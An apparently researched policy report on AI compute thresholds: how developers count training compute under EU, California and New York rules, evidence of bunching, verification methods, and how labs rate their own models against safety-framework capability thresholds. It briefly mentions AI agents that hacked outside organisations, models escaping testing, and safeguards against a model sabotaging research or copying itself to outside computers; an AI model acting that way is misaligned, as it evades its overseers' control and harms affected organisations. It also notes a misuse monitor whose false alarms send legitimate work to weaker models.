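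Leaving out discarded samples can be enough to bring the total under the threshold. Processing text without training on it takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a model of Rowan's size uses 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP to write five trillion tokens. Suppose that Rowan keeps a tenth of those tokens and counts only the computation behind them. The count for synthetic data falls to 0.1 × 10^24 and the total to 9.9 × 10^24, just under the threshold. An engineer could easily make that mistake in good faith, since it seems natural to count only the data that went into the model.

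Rowan could also get below the threshold lawfully. It could publish the synthetic data, which would let it leave that item out of its total. The annex sets no date by which the data has to be public, so Rowan might try this after training. Or it could shorten pre-training to 13 trillion tokens, which would bring the total down to 9.6 × 10^24. If several developers did the same, their totals would bunch just below 10^25 even though none of them had understated its compute.

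Erben and colleagues proposed a different counting rule, which would excuse developers from detailed tracking of minor operations that together use less than 20% of the total. Rowan's synthetic data and post-training come to about 17%, so under this rule it could probably have left out both and reported 9.0 × 10^24. They thought an error of that size was harmless for a threshold meant to separate models by factors of ten. That is reasonable for a typical model, but less so for one like Rowan's, which is close enough to the threshold that the omission could decide whether it is counted as over.

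Post-training may soon matter more than synthetic data for developers like Rowan. According to estimates in the same study, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, which is one part of post-training, used about 1% as much compute as pre-training for Meta's Llama 3 405B, while post-training accounted for about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek's R1 model. If post-training made up a fifth of Rowan's total compute, that total would be at least 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP even without synthetic data.

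### Lobbying over the threshold

At least one company asked officials not to require tracking of compute used for synthetic data, the item that puts Rowan over the threshold. The request appears in *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a company position paper in the lobby register of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament. Its text does not identify the company, which wrote it while the Commission was still drafting the guidelines. The company also wanted the threshold raised to 10^26 FLOP, ideally before the duties began to apply in August 2025.

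The company argued that developers rarely train on all the synthetic data they generate and cannot isolate the compute used to produce the part they do train on. The Commission's final rule partly avoids this problem, because a developer that counts everything it generated does not need to isolate that part. But counting everything also gives the highest possible figure, so the company presumably did not prefer this approach.

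The company also preferred capability tests to compute counts, and suggested letting developers choose a capability test as an alternative. This would suit developers of large models with mediocre capabilities, but it would also let developers pick whichever test gave them lighter duties.

The Commission had considered adding the compute of an original model to that of any later modification, so that a small change could push the sum over 10^25 FLOP. In the same paper, the company warned of "perverse incentives, such as avoiding minor safety modifications" to remain below the threshold. The final rule largely removes this problem for companies that adapt someone else's model. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For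 an original model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, a third is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, far more than a minor safety change would take.

The original developer gets no such allowance. If Rowan had used only public synthetic data, it would be at 9.8 × 10^24 and could add only 0.2 × 10^24 before crossing the threshold. Extra training to make the model refuse dangerous requests changes its parameters, so that compute counts. Rowan would then have to choose between that training and its exemption, which is the incentive the company described.

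These requests are evidence that the company thought the systemic-risk duties worth avoiding and the treatment of synthetic data worth arguing about. They don't show that it understated anything. It asked openly for a less burdensome rule, as companies in every industry do.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reports that France and Germany had also pushed for a higher threshold, to ease the burden on local companies. Their position suggests that they expected European developers' models to fall between the existing threshold and a higher one. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision too, so the idea was not only meant to help industry.

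Erben and colleagues also recommended 10^26 FLOP. They thought the existing threshold would capture older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and they wanted officials to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They acknowledged a good argument for lowering the threshold instead: as training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold. They chose the higher threshold because officials can examine only a limited number of models properly.

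The Commission can change the threshold through a *delegated act*, a measure that fills in or adjusts details of an existing law. In February 2026 it listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, according to an internal note summarised in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). Two months later it still had not committed to an update, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). A developer planning a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP might therefore hope that the duties will no longer apply by the time the run finishes. That gives it a reason to delay its notice, although the law does not allow this.

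### California and New York

Two American states set their compute thresholds ten times higher and also take the company's size into account. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

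New York's RAISE Act originally used a spending test. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute, and applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on training such models. The two thresholds for models nearly coincide, since 10^26 operations cost about $112 million at $2 per chip-hour and half the H100's peak speed. At $1.50 per chip-hour they would cost $84 million, so falling chip prices could have exempted a model that took the same number of operations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to replace the spending test with a $500 million revenue test like California's. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

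A revenue test changes who gains from reporting a low compute figure. A start-up with little revenue can announce a run of 3 × 10^26 operations and still avoid California's heaviest duties, so it has less reason to understate its compute there than in Europe. A company with revenue of $5 billion can avoid those duties only by staying below the compute threshold. It would struggle to understate its revenue, since auditors check that figure and investors want it to be high. Only companies with revenue close to $500 million have much reason to care about the exact amount, and moving a few sales into the next year would usually delay the duties by only a year.

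California's counting rule is also less detailed than the EU's. It covers the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications, but it does not mention synthetic data. If Rowan multiplied all its compute by ten, it would reach 1.08 × 10^26 by the EU's method, but its lawyers could argue for 9.8 × 10^25 in California. Rowan could then honestly tell the EU that it had passed 10^26 and tell California that it had not.

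### Models that stay inside the company

The EU's duties fall on companies that place a model on the European market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Yet the Commission wants notice before training ends and treats a model's lifecycle as beginning with its pre-training run. These positions are consistent when a developer trains a model to sell it, but they are harder to reconcile when the company uses the model only internally or has not decided what to do with it.

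This leaves room for a developer to withhold information. It could call a very large model a research prototype, let its own engineers use it for months, and notify the Commission only when it decides to release it. The claim that it had no plans to sell the model would be hard to disprove, especially since companies do abandon models. Meanwhile, outsiders would see only the smaller models it had released.

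The dispute became practical in 2026, when the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The article reports that the cases raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. A developer could argue that a model under test falls under the Act's exclusion for research. The Commission could reply that developers have to manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release. In July 2026 the Commission had listed AI acting outside human control among the risks its rules address, but that does not settle whether the rules cover a model that nobody has offered for sale.

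If the Commission can demand information about unreleased models, developers will have to account for the compute of their strongest systems. Otherwise, they will still be able to lawfully avoid giving a figure by keeping a model in-house. This is less of a problem in California, because SB 53 applies from the start of training, whether or not the developer releases the model. Large developers there must also send the state government summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using such models internally.

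### Does the EU threshold still matter to the largest developers?

A developer with one of the largest training runs, at 10^26 FLOP or more, would have to leave out at least 90% of its compute to fall below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Neither the synthetic-data rule nor the 30% margin allows a reduction nearly that large. The threshold therefore gives leading companies almost no reason to understate the compute used for their flagship models.

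The leading companies also gain less from keeping one more model out of the systemic-risk class. The European Commission notes that a developer may be able to create some safeguards once and apply them to all its models. A company must hire evaluators and set up a procedure for reporting incidents for its first systemic-risk model, but it can use them again for later ones. The incentive to stay below the threshold should therefore be strongest for developers approaching it for the first time. There may be many of them, since Bertuzzi wrote in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months.

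Still, the largest developers also make smaller models. The distilled model with 50 billion parameters used 6 × 10^24 FLOP by the Commission's rules, and a company with a much larger parent model could lawfully release it without notifying the Commission. But someone who inferred the model's abilities from that figure would probably underestimate them, because the calculation leaves out the parent's compute. If the company knew how well the model performed and encouraged that inference, it would be understating the model's capability, even though the compute figure was accurate.

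A higher threshold would also change which companies feel the pressure. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, Rowan would no longer need to worry about its synthetic data, but a developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP would face the same choices, with far more money at stake and perhaps hundreds of billions of discarded samples to classify.

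## What developers disclose about compute, and what outsiders find

If developers in Rowan's position keep their totals below 10^25 FLOP, either by using less compute or by leaving some of it out of the count, their reported figures should cluster just below that threshold. Economists call this *bunching*. French labour law is a useful comparison because researchers studying it could check what companies reported against a second set of records.

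### French firms with 49 employees

French companies take on extra duties when they reach 50 employees, such as setting up a works council to represent staff and sharing profits with them. Far more companies declare 49 employees than 50. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and van Reenen, 2016) used distortions like this one to estimate what the rules cost, with data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007. A firm that stops at 49 gives up the profit it could have made by growing, so the number of firms that stop there, and the size they would otherwise have reached, indicate how much firms would pay to avoid the rules. The estimated cost was equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour.

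Studies of this kind generally rely on the headcount that employers report on their tax returns. In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) compared that headcount with payroll records, in which companies list every employee and face heavy fines for leaving anyone out. The spike at 49 disappeared when they used the payroll records to recalculate the figure the tax form asks for, which is the average number of employees at the end of each quarter.

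Many firms misreport their headcount for innocent reasons. Among firms just below the 50-employee threshold, about half declared fewer employees than the payroll records showed. Among firms with 50 real employees, that share jumped to about 70%. Careless bookkeeping would not explain why firms with 50 employees became more likely to leave out exactly one person, firms with 51 to leave out exactly two, and so on, which brought each firm's declared headcount to 49.

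Under-reporting headcount also helped firms avoid works councils. The share of firms with an active council the following year rose from about 25% to 60% when the declared headcount passed 49, but hardly changed when the real headcount reached 50. Firms faced no tax penalty for putting a wrong headcount on the tax return, and a union looking for companies without a council could usually see only the published figure. The firms that under-reported kept growing about as fast as the others.

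A spike in reported figures can come from firms that stay small or from firms that only claim to be small, and it was impossible to tell which from the tax returns alone. AI developers near 10^25 FLOP risk more by reporting a false figure than French employers did, because the EU can fine them. But outsiders have no equivalent of the payroll records to check the developers' figures against.

### Could anyone see bunching at 10^25 FLOP?

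Epoch AI lists 33 models, the latest from mid-2025, that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It took the figure for Inflection-2 from the developer's announcement and worked out the other figures from other evidence. It rates nine entries as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative, and gives no figure for eight of the speculative ones. It found another 22 models that are probably below that threshold but might be above it.

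Six of the estimates lie just over the threshold, between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, but they are too rough to show that developers were not trying to stay below it. For example, the developer of Inflection-2.5 said that the model had used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 by Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4. Epoch AI instead listed the model at 1.0 × 10^25, which put it over the threshold, because it reasonably assumed that the model had used at least as much compute as its weaker predecessor.

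When a developer publishes too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI can infer training compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, it estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. *Estimation*, a guide to Epoch AI's database, sorts estimates into three grades of confidence. Nine times out of ten, the true value should lie within a factor of 3 of the estimate in the best grade, and within factors of 10 and 31 in the other two.

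Suppose 20 developers all stopped training at exactly 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP to avoid the EU's duties, an extreme case of bunching. If outsiders' estimates were all of the best grade, with errors equally likely in either direction, about nine of the 20 models would appear to be over the threshold. About 18 of the estimates would be spread between 3.2 × 10^24 and 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP, too widely for anyone to notice a spike.

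Epoch AI's list could also miss a mediocre model that a small company had deliberately kept under the threshold, because Epoch AI searched thoroughly among companies known to have a lot of hardware but looked for others mainly through high benchmark scores. The list ends before the EU's duties began in August 2025. The Commission has better information about individual models, but only developers of models above the threshold notify it, so it knows least about models just below the threshold, where bunching would occur.

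Compute data are even scarcer for newer models. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, reports that half of the notable models in Epoch AI's data have no compute estimate, and that almost none of the past year's leading models has even a rough one. Outsiders therefore have no evidence of bunching at the 10^25 FLOP threshold, and would have none even if it were common. There should soon be enough models to test for it, since *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models above the threshold by the end of 2028. With accurate compute figures for models on both sides of the threshold, a statistician could look for bunching.

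Even an accurate figure just under the threshold would need interpreting, because developers have ordinary reasons to stop training early. OpenAI could have trained GPT-5 on more compute, but Epoch AI explains that expanding the later stages of training takes a lot of testing and high-quality data. OpenAI was short of time because rivals were winning its customers. A smaller company might stop at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP because its rented chips could do no more by the launch date.

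### Which companies publish their compute

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose, nine of them about compute. The compute questions cover the final training run and the total including experiments separately. The researchers invited 23 companies to report on their flagship models. Seven did so, and the researchers gathered public information on another six. Two researchers scored each answer independently, agreeing 89.4% of the time, and the companies could respond before the scores became final.

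| Compute questions answered, out of nine | Companies |
|---|---|
| 9 | IBM, Writer |
| 4 | DeepSeek |
| 2 | AI21 Labs, Meta |
| 1 | Alibaba, Amazon, Google, xAI |
| 0 | Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI |

Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much compute their final training runs used. Both sell mainly to businesses, and IBM's models are small by industry standards. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, including $2 million for the final pre-training run. The companies whose models probably used the most compute disclosed the least. OpenAI submitted a report but scored zero on compute.

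The average score across all 100 questions fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, partly because the questions were stricter, with 55 of them new. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to the project's own summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The compute questions changed less than most, and at least one company clearly disclosed less in response to them. AI21 Labs reported a training run of 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025.

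### Why the others stay silent

Compute thresholds explain little of this nondisclosure. AI21's 2024 training compute figure was 6% of the EU threshold, while Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, the largest known training run, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 50 times the threshold. Neither company could plausibly have changed its EU duties by not publishing its compute. Regulators can also get the figures without the public seeing them. Ritchie argues that the companies could publish their numbers within a day, because they already have to track them for regulatory reporting.

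OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training compute in March 2023, citing competition and safety. EU negotiators did not agree on the AI Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold until that December, so the timing doesn't fit the idea that OpenAI withheld the figure to avoid the threshold.

Trade secrecy is a better explanation. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies investing heavily in compute see it as a competitive advantage and stay opaque on purpose. Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler (2026), in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, want companies to publish compute figures so the public can work out how much of AI's progress comes from bigger training runs and how much from better methods. A rival could use the same figures to work out whether it needs more chips or better ideas, which gives companies a reason to keep them secret.

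But secrecy does not fully explain what companies disclose, because companies in similar positions disclose different amounts. DeepSeek competes with the leading American developers and answered more of the compute questions than any of them. Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosure depends largely on each organisation's own choices. Habit probably plays a part too. Once the best-known companies had stopped publishing compute figures, a newcomer that left them out of a launch announcement was doing what its competitors did.

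A developer's silence about training compute is weak evidence that its model is large, because developers with much smaller models stay silent too. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company wanted to be "extremely transparent", but according to Ritchie, no developer of a leading model had directly reported its training compute by December.

### Export controls and DeepSeek's $5.6 million

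US export controls give Chinese developers a separate reason to understate their compute, particularly the chips they own more than the FLOP they use. In October 2022 the United States barred exports of Nvidia's best AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips, and the US blocked that too a year later. A Chinese company that admitted to having banned chips could expose its suppliers to prosecution and give American officials an argument for tighter controls.

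If the model is good, reporting few chips also makes the company's engineers look highly skilled, an advantage that a low compute figure in Europe lacks. The same low number can therefore both reassure export officials and impress customers.

DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips for about $5.6 million, and noted that this excluded earlier research and experiments. Many readers missed the qualification. In January 2025 commentators compared the figure with American companies' spending on whole research programmes and data centres, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. A fairer comparison was with another model's training cost. Epoch AI quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". By that comparison DeepSeek's model was several times cheaper, an impressive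 but much less startling difference.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, call the $5.6 million reported for DeepSeek's V3 misleadingly low because it left out the training of R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek used to improve V3 by distillation. They are right that R1's training belongs in a full account of V3's cost, but it may not have added much. In September 2025 DeepSeek published a version of its R1 paper in *Nature* that put the cost of turning V3's base model into R1 at $294,000, on 512 H800 chips. If the version of R1 used to improve V3 cost about as much, leaving it out lowered the reported figure by about 5%.

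The research and experiments were probably a much larger omission. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs took 22.6% of research and development compute spending at the Chinese developer MiniMax and 9.6% at OpenAI. If V3's final run took a share in that range, compute for the whole effort would have cost between $25 million and $58 million. This estimate is rough because the percentages cover all the models each company released over about a year.

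The argument over chips was about DeepSeek's total stock. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, said in January 2025 that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s but could not talk about them because of export controls. The US had never allowed Nvidia to sell H100s to China. The research firm SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 chips, but thought that only around 10,000 were H100s, with another 10,000 H800s and the rest mostly H20s, a weaker chip that was legal to export at the time. Wang's claim implies smuggling on a huge scale, much more than SemiAnalysis's estimate does.

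None of this contradicts DeepSeek's account of the training run. A cluster of 2,048 chips would complete 2.788 million chip-hours in about 57 days, and a company with 50,000 chips could easily set aside that many. In the supplementary material to the *Nature* paper, DeepSeek disclosed that it also owned A100s, an older Nvidia chip covered by the 2022 controls, and had used them in preparatory work. In June 2025 a US official alleged that the company had large volumes of H100s, and Nvidia answered that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Both were interested parties, and neither published purchase records. The published evidence does not settle whether DeepSeek understated its total chip stock.

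### What two Chinese companies had to disclose in 2026

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose their finances to investors. Denain and Wu used the listing documents to compare what each company spent on compute for research and development with the likely cost of its final training runs.

| | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
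| Research and development compute | $141 million | $216 million |
| Estimated share spent on final runs | 22.6% | 12.3% |

The companies reported the spending totals, but the shares are estimates. Hailuo 02, a video model that could have cost between $5 million and $51 million, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's final-run total. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%.

These documents contain more about total compute spending than most American developers publish, and the companies produced them to raise money from investors. They are less useful for checking compliance with export controls. The totals are in money, so Denain and Wu had to assume which chips the companies used. Z.ai's figure is also a lower bound, because it covers only the computing services the company bought from others and leaves out research on its own machines.

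### How to check a compute figure

In a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, included in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) discuss three ways to verify training compute: comparing different measurement methods, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters. Some can be used to check a figure a developer has declared, and others might reveal a training run it never mentioned.

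An inspector can estimate training compute with both of the Commission's methods, one based on the model and its data and the other on the chips, and compare the results. DeepSeek published the inputs to both for DeepSeek-V3. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the first method gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, enough for about 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP if the chips had always run at their standard peak speed. The two figures agree if the chips averaged about 33% of that peak. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs, so the published numbers are believable.

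DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in a less precise format that the chips handle faster. The average falls to about 22% of the peak speed that Denain and Wu use for that format, which is still within the range they assume for H800s.

The check has two weaknesses. The first is that a wide range of chip speeds is believable. A developer whose chips ran at 50% of their peak and performed 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP could claim that they ran at 30% and performed 9.0 × 10^24. The number of chips and hours would be the same in both versions, so only someone with detailed logs could detect the lie. The second weakness is that outsiders cannot verify the amount of training data. The developer would have to understate it by 40% for the first method to give the same false total, and releasing the model's weights would let outsiders count the parameters but not the tokens.

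Both calculations can also leave out the same work. If a developer omits the chips that generated its synthetic data, and omits the generated text from the first method, the two results will match but both will be too low.

**Monitoring clusters.** Large data centres are hard to hide, and outsiders can estimate how many chips they hold. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known one, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. At 40% of their peak speed, that many chips could perform 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold, in roughly ten hours. Someone monitoring the site's power use could tell that it was busy, but not whether it had trained one model above the threshold that month, trained twenty, or only answered customers' questions.

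A small cluster can reach 10^25 FLOP. About 3,300 H100s running for 90 days at the same speed are enough, and a developer could rent them from several cloud companies. Monitoring clusters is therefore better suited to finding an undeclared run of 10^27 FLOP than to checking whether Rowan used 9.8 × 10^24 or 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP.

Outside estimates of compute can fail when a company uses its chips for many purposes. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million H100s. The range is wide because nobody outside Google knows how it divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and its other AI products.

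Whistleblowers can supply internal emails that expose a false compute figure even when the error is within the Commission's 30% margin, where no measurement could reveal it. But employees may not know that a figure is false. If one team generates synthetic data, another runs pre-training and a lawyer adds up the total, each may see only their own part and notice nothing wrong. Employees also cannot report an undercount that everyone at the company believes is correct. A lack of reports is weak evidence that a figure is accurate, since staff may be keeping quiet out of loyalty or fear.

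Financial records offer a further check on reported compute. Casper and colleagues recommend that developers submit itemised accounts that an auditor can examine, and that laws set separate thresholds for cost and compute, so that an error or fraud in one can show up in the other. Cloud companies' invoices are the closest equivalent to the French payroll records. A cloud company wants payment for every chip-hour, so it has no reason to leave any out, and the customer cannot easily alter the cloud company's copy. Invoices would cover all the research compute of a company like MiniMax, which rents everything, but would miss the machines that Z.ai owns. They would be of little use for checking Google, which trains its models on its own chips in its own data centres.

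## Capability thresholds in developers' own safety frameworks

An inspector can check a compute figure against a cloud company's invoices, but there is no similar record of what a model can do. The developer assesses its own model, and can avoid the expensive safeguards in its safety framework by deciding that the model is below a capability threshold.

### From test to release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of dangerous capability, including cybersecurity, and sets High and Critical thresholds for each. A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development, according to the OpenAI announcement quoted in All Global News' *OpenAI May Loosen AI Safeguards Amidst Competition*.

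OpenAI counts a model as High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. No test measures this directly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three substitutes: hacking puzzles, a set of real flaws in web applications, and simulated networks that the model must attack from start to finish. A model must pass all three to count as High, but passing them does not guarantee that rating. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI staff, reviews the results with the company's leadership.

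At Anthropic, staff experts assess the models and draft a Risk Report every three to six months. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. They then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the board. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models.

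The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one. An internal governance body must accept a written safety argument before the company releases a model that has reached such a level.

A High rating can mean more work and fewer customers for a company. Before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI paid testers to spend 3,526 hours trying to defeat its cybersecurity safeguards. It also built a monitor that reads users' requests and the model's answers. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, only 37% of the requests the monitor flagged belonged to the categories it was built to detect. OpenAI accepted many false alarms to catch more of the dangerous requests, but a false alarm can send a paying customer's legitimate work to a weaker model. Customers who often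 do risky security work also have to verify their identity.

Reaching other thresholds would have triggered far more demanding requirements. Anthropic's earlier policy implied that some future models would need protection against theft by state-backed hackers. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's 2026 rewrite, thought the company could provide that protection in time only by pausing development, possibly for years, or by taking an equally drastic step.

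### Why a company's judgement might lean low

The argument for suspicion is that each company decides whether its own model has crossed a threshold, and crossing one is expensive for the company. When the evidence supports more than one answer, as it usually does, the company will tend to choose the cheaper one, either deliberately or because its staff find it easier to believe.

The incentive to understate capabilities depends on how much the safeguards cost. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its model has crossed a threshold, and expects to lose $500 million through accidents, lawsuits and embarrassment if the model has crossed and it does nothing. Doing nothing then costs it $150 million on average. If the safeguards cost $20 million, a developer that cares only about money will apply them, and can call this a precaution. It would do the same at any probability above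 4%. But if the framework demands a pause that costs $4 billion, the same developer will prefer to say that the model has not crossed the threshold, even if it is certain that the model has. The incentive should therefore be strongest where the safeguards are very expensive or do not exist yet.

With few exceptions, companies decide for themselves whether their models have crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic wrongly decides that a model has not crossed that threshold, the policy does not require the review that might have corrected the mistake. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can still request an outside review, and Anthropic has also invited one voluntarily.

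A developer also decides whether an update counts as a new model that needs testing. Google promises to run new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. In February 2026 it released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Google said that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied. It later added that it had done further safety tests. A week after the release, Google published Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher, who presents the findings of a watchdog called the Midas Project, infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. The scores make this plausible but don't prove it, because developers can also raise scores by giving an old model more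 time to think.

The evidence on whether a model has crossed a threshold is often ambiguous, and it has become more so as models improve. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating research, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than the company liked. Even when a threshold is a precise number, developers can dispute which models it covers. In August 2025, xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, Gallagher reports, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding.

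An ambiguous result produces a low rating only when the framework lets the company assume that a model is below a threshold until shown otherwise. From October 2024, Anthropic's policy required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a threshold. Under that rule, a company has to treat an unclear result as a reason for safeguards. Testing conventions can have the same effect. When a model refuses a dangerous request during a capability test, OpenAI counts the refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model could have complied. If that assumption is wrong, the model looks more dangerous than it is. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, points out that this is a choice about which error to prefer.

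OpenAI has also given a model a rating that restricted the company's own work, based on preliminary evidence. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company could not rule out Critical capability in its upcoming Astra model. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before and was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security controls. A developer that always chose the less restrictive rating would have waited for more tests. Still, OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny at the time, and had to state in the same announcement that Astra had played no part in the exploitation of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

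### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on February 5, 2026. It was the first to pass all three cybersecurity tests, and completed 80% of the simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for its predecessor. The security company Irregular got more mixed results in its own tests, where the model solved none of the challenges that required planning and carrying out a multi-stage attack under realistic constraints. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence of High capability but could not rule it out, so it treated the model as High and applied its safeguards against misuse by customers.

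The framework also called for safeguards against the model itself misbehaving inside OpenAI, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. In a note in the system card, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that every model with High cybersecurity capability needed these safeguards before internal use. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when a model combined that capability with *long-range autonomy*, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy, so it concluded that the safeguards were unnecessary.

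The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore California's SB 53. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied and that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities based on proxy evaluations". OpenAI said internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

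OpenAI's position on what the framework required looks weak. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording looked unambiguous to him, and Gallagher names two other commentators who agreed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside review of the 2025 text, had already interpreted cybersecurity as the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend). A company is entitled to correct a badly written rule, but the Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have done so before the release.

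It is less clear whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for it and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model completes by typing commands into a computer. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The system card also reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that GPT-5.3-Codex still produced new results after tens of hours of work on a problem. Long-range autonomy in OpenAI's sense may require more than persistence, but these results make it hard to conclude that the model lacked the ability.

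OpenAI also applied different standards of proof to hacking and autonomy in the same document. It applied safeguards for hacking because it could not rule the capability out, but withheld them for autonomy because it had not seen the capability demonstrated, even though its tests for autonomy were worse. If it had applied the hacking standard to autonomy, the model would have needed the extra safeguards even on OpenAI's reading of the framework.

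The difference matches the consequences each choice would have had for OpenAI. The company had spent months preparing its safeguards against misuse. For internal use, it had a monitoring system that reviewed the model's activity only afterwards, and OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that this would not have been adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks. A finding of long-range autonomy could therefore have delayed the model, or at least kept OpenAI's own engineers from using it. This is circumstantial evidence of pressure, but it does not show that anyone on the Safety Advisory Group privately believed the model was autonomous.

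It is also unclear whether OpenAI understated the model's capabilities. The company disclosed in the system card that the tests were proxies and that it lacked better ones. The spokesperson also mentioned the proxies, although readers might have taken "confirmed by internal expert judgments" to mean more than the evidence could support. California's attorney general declined to confirm or deny an investigation, and no public enforcement action appears to have followed.

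### Pressure and precaution at Anthropic

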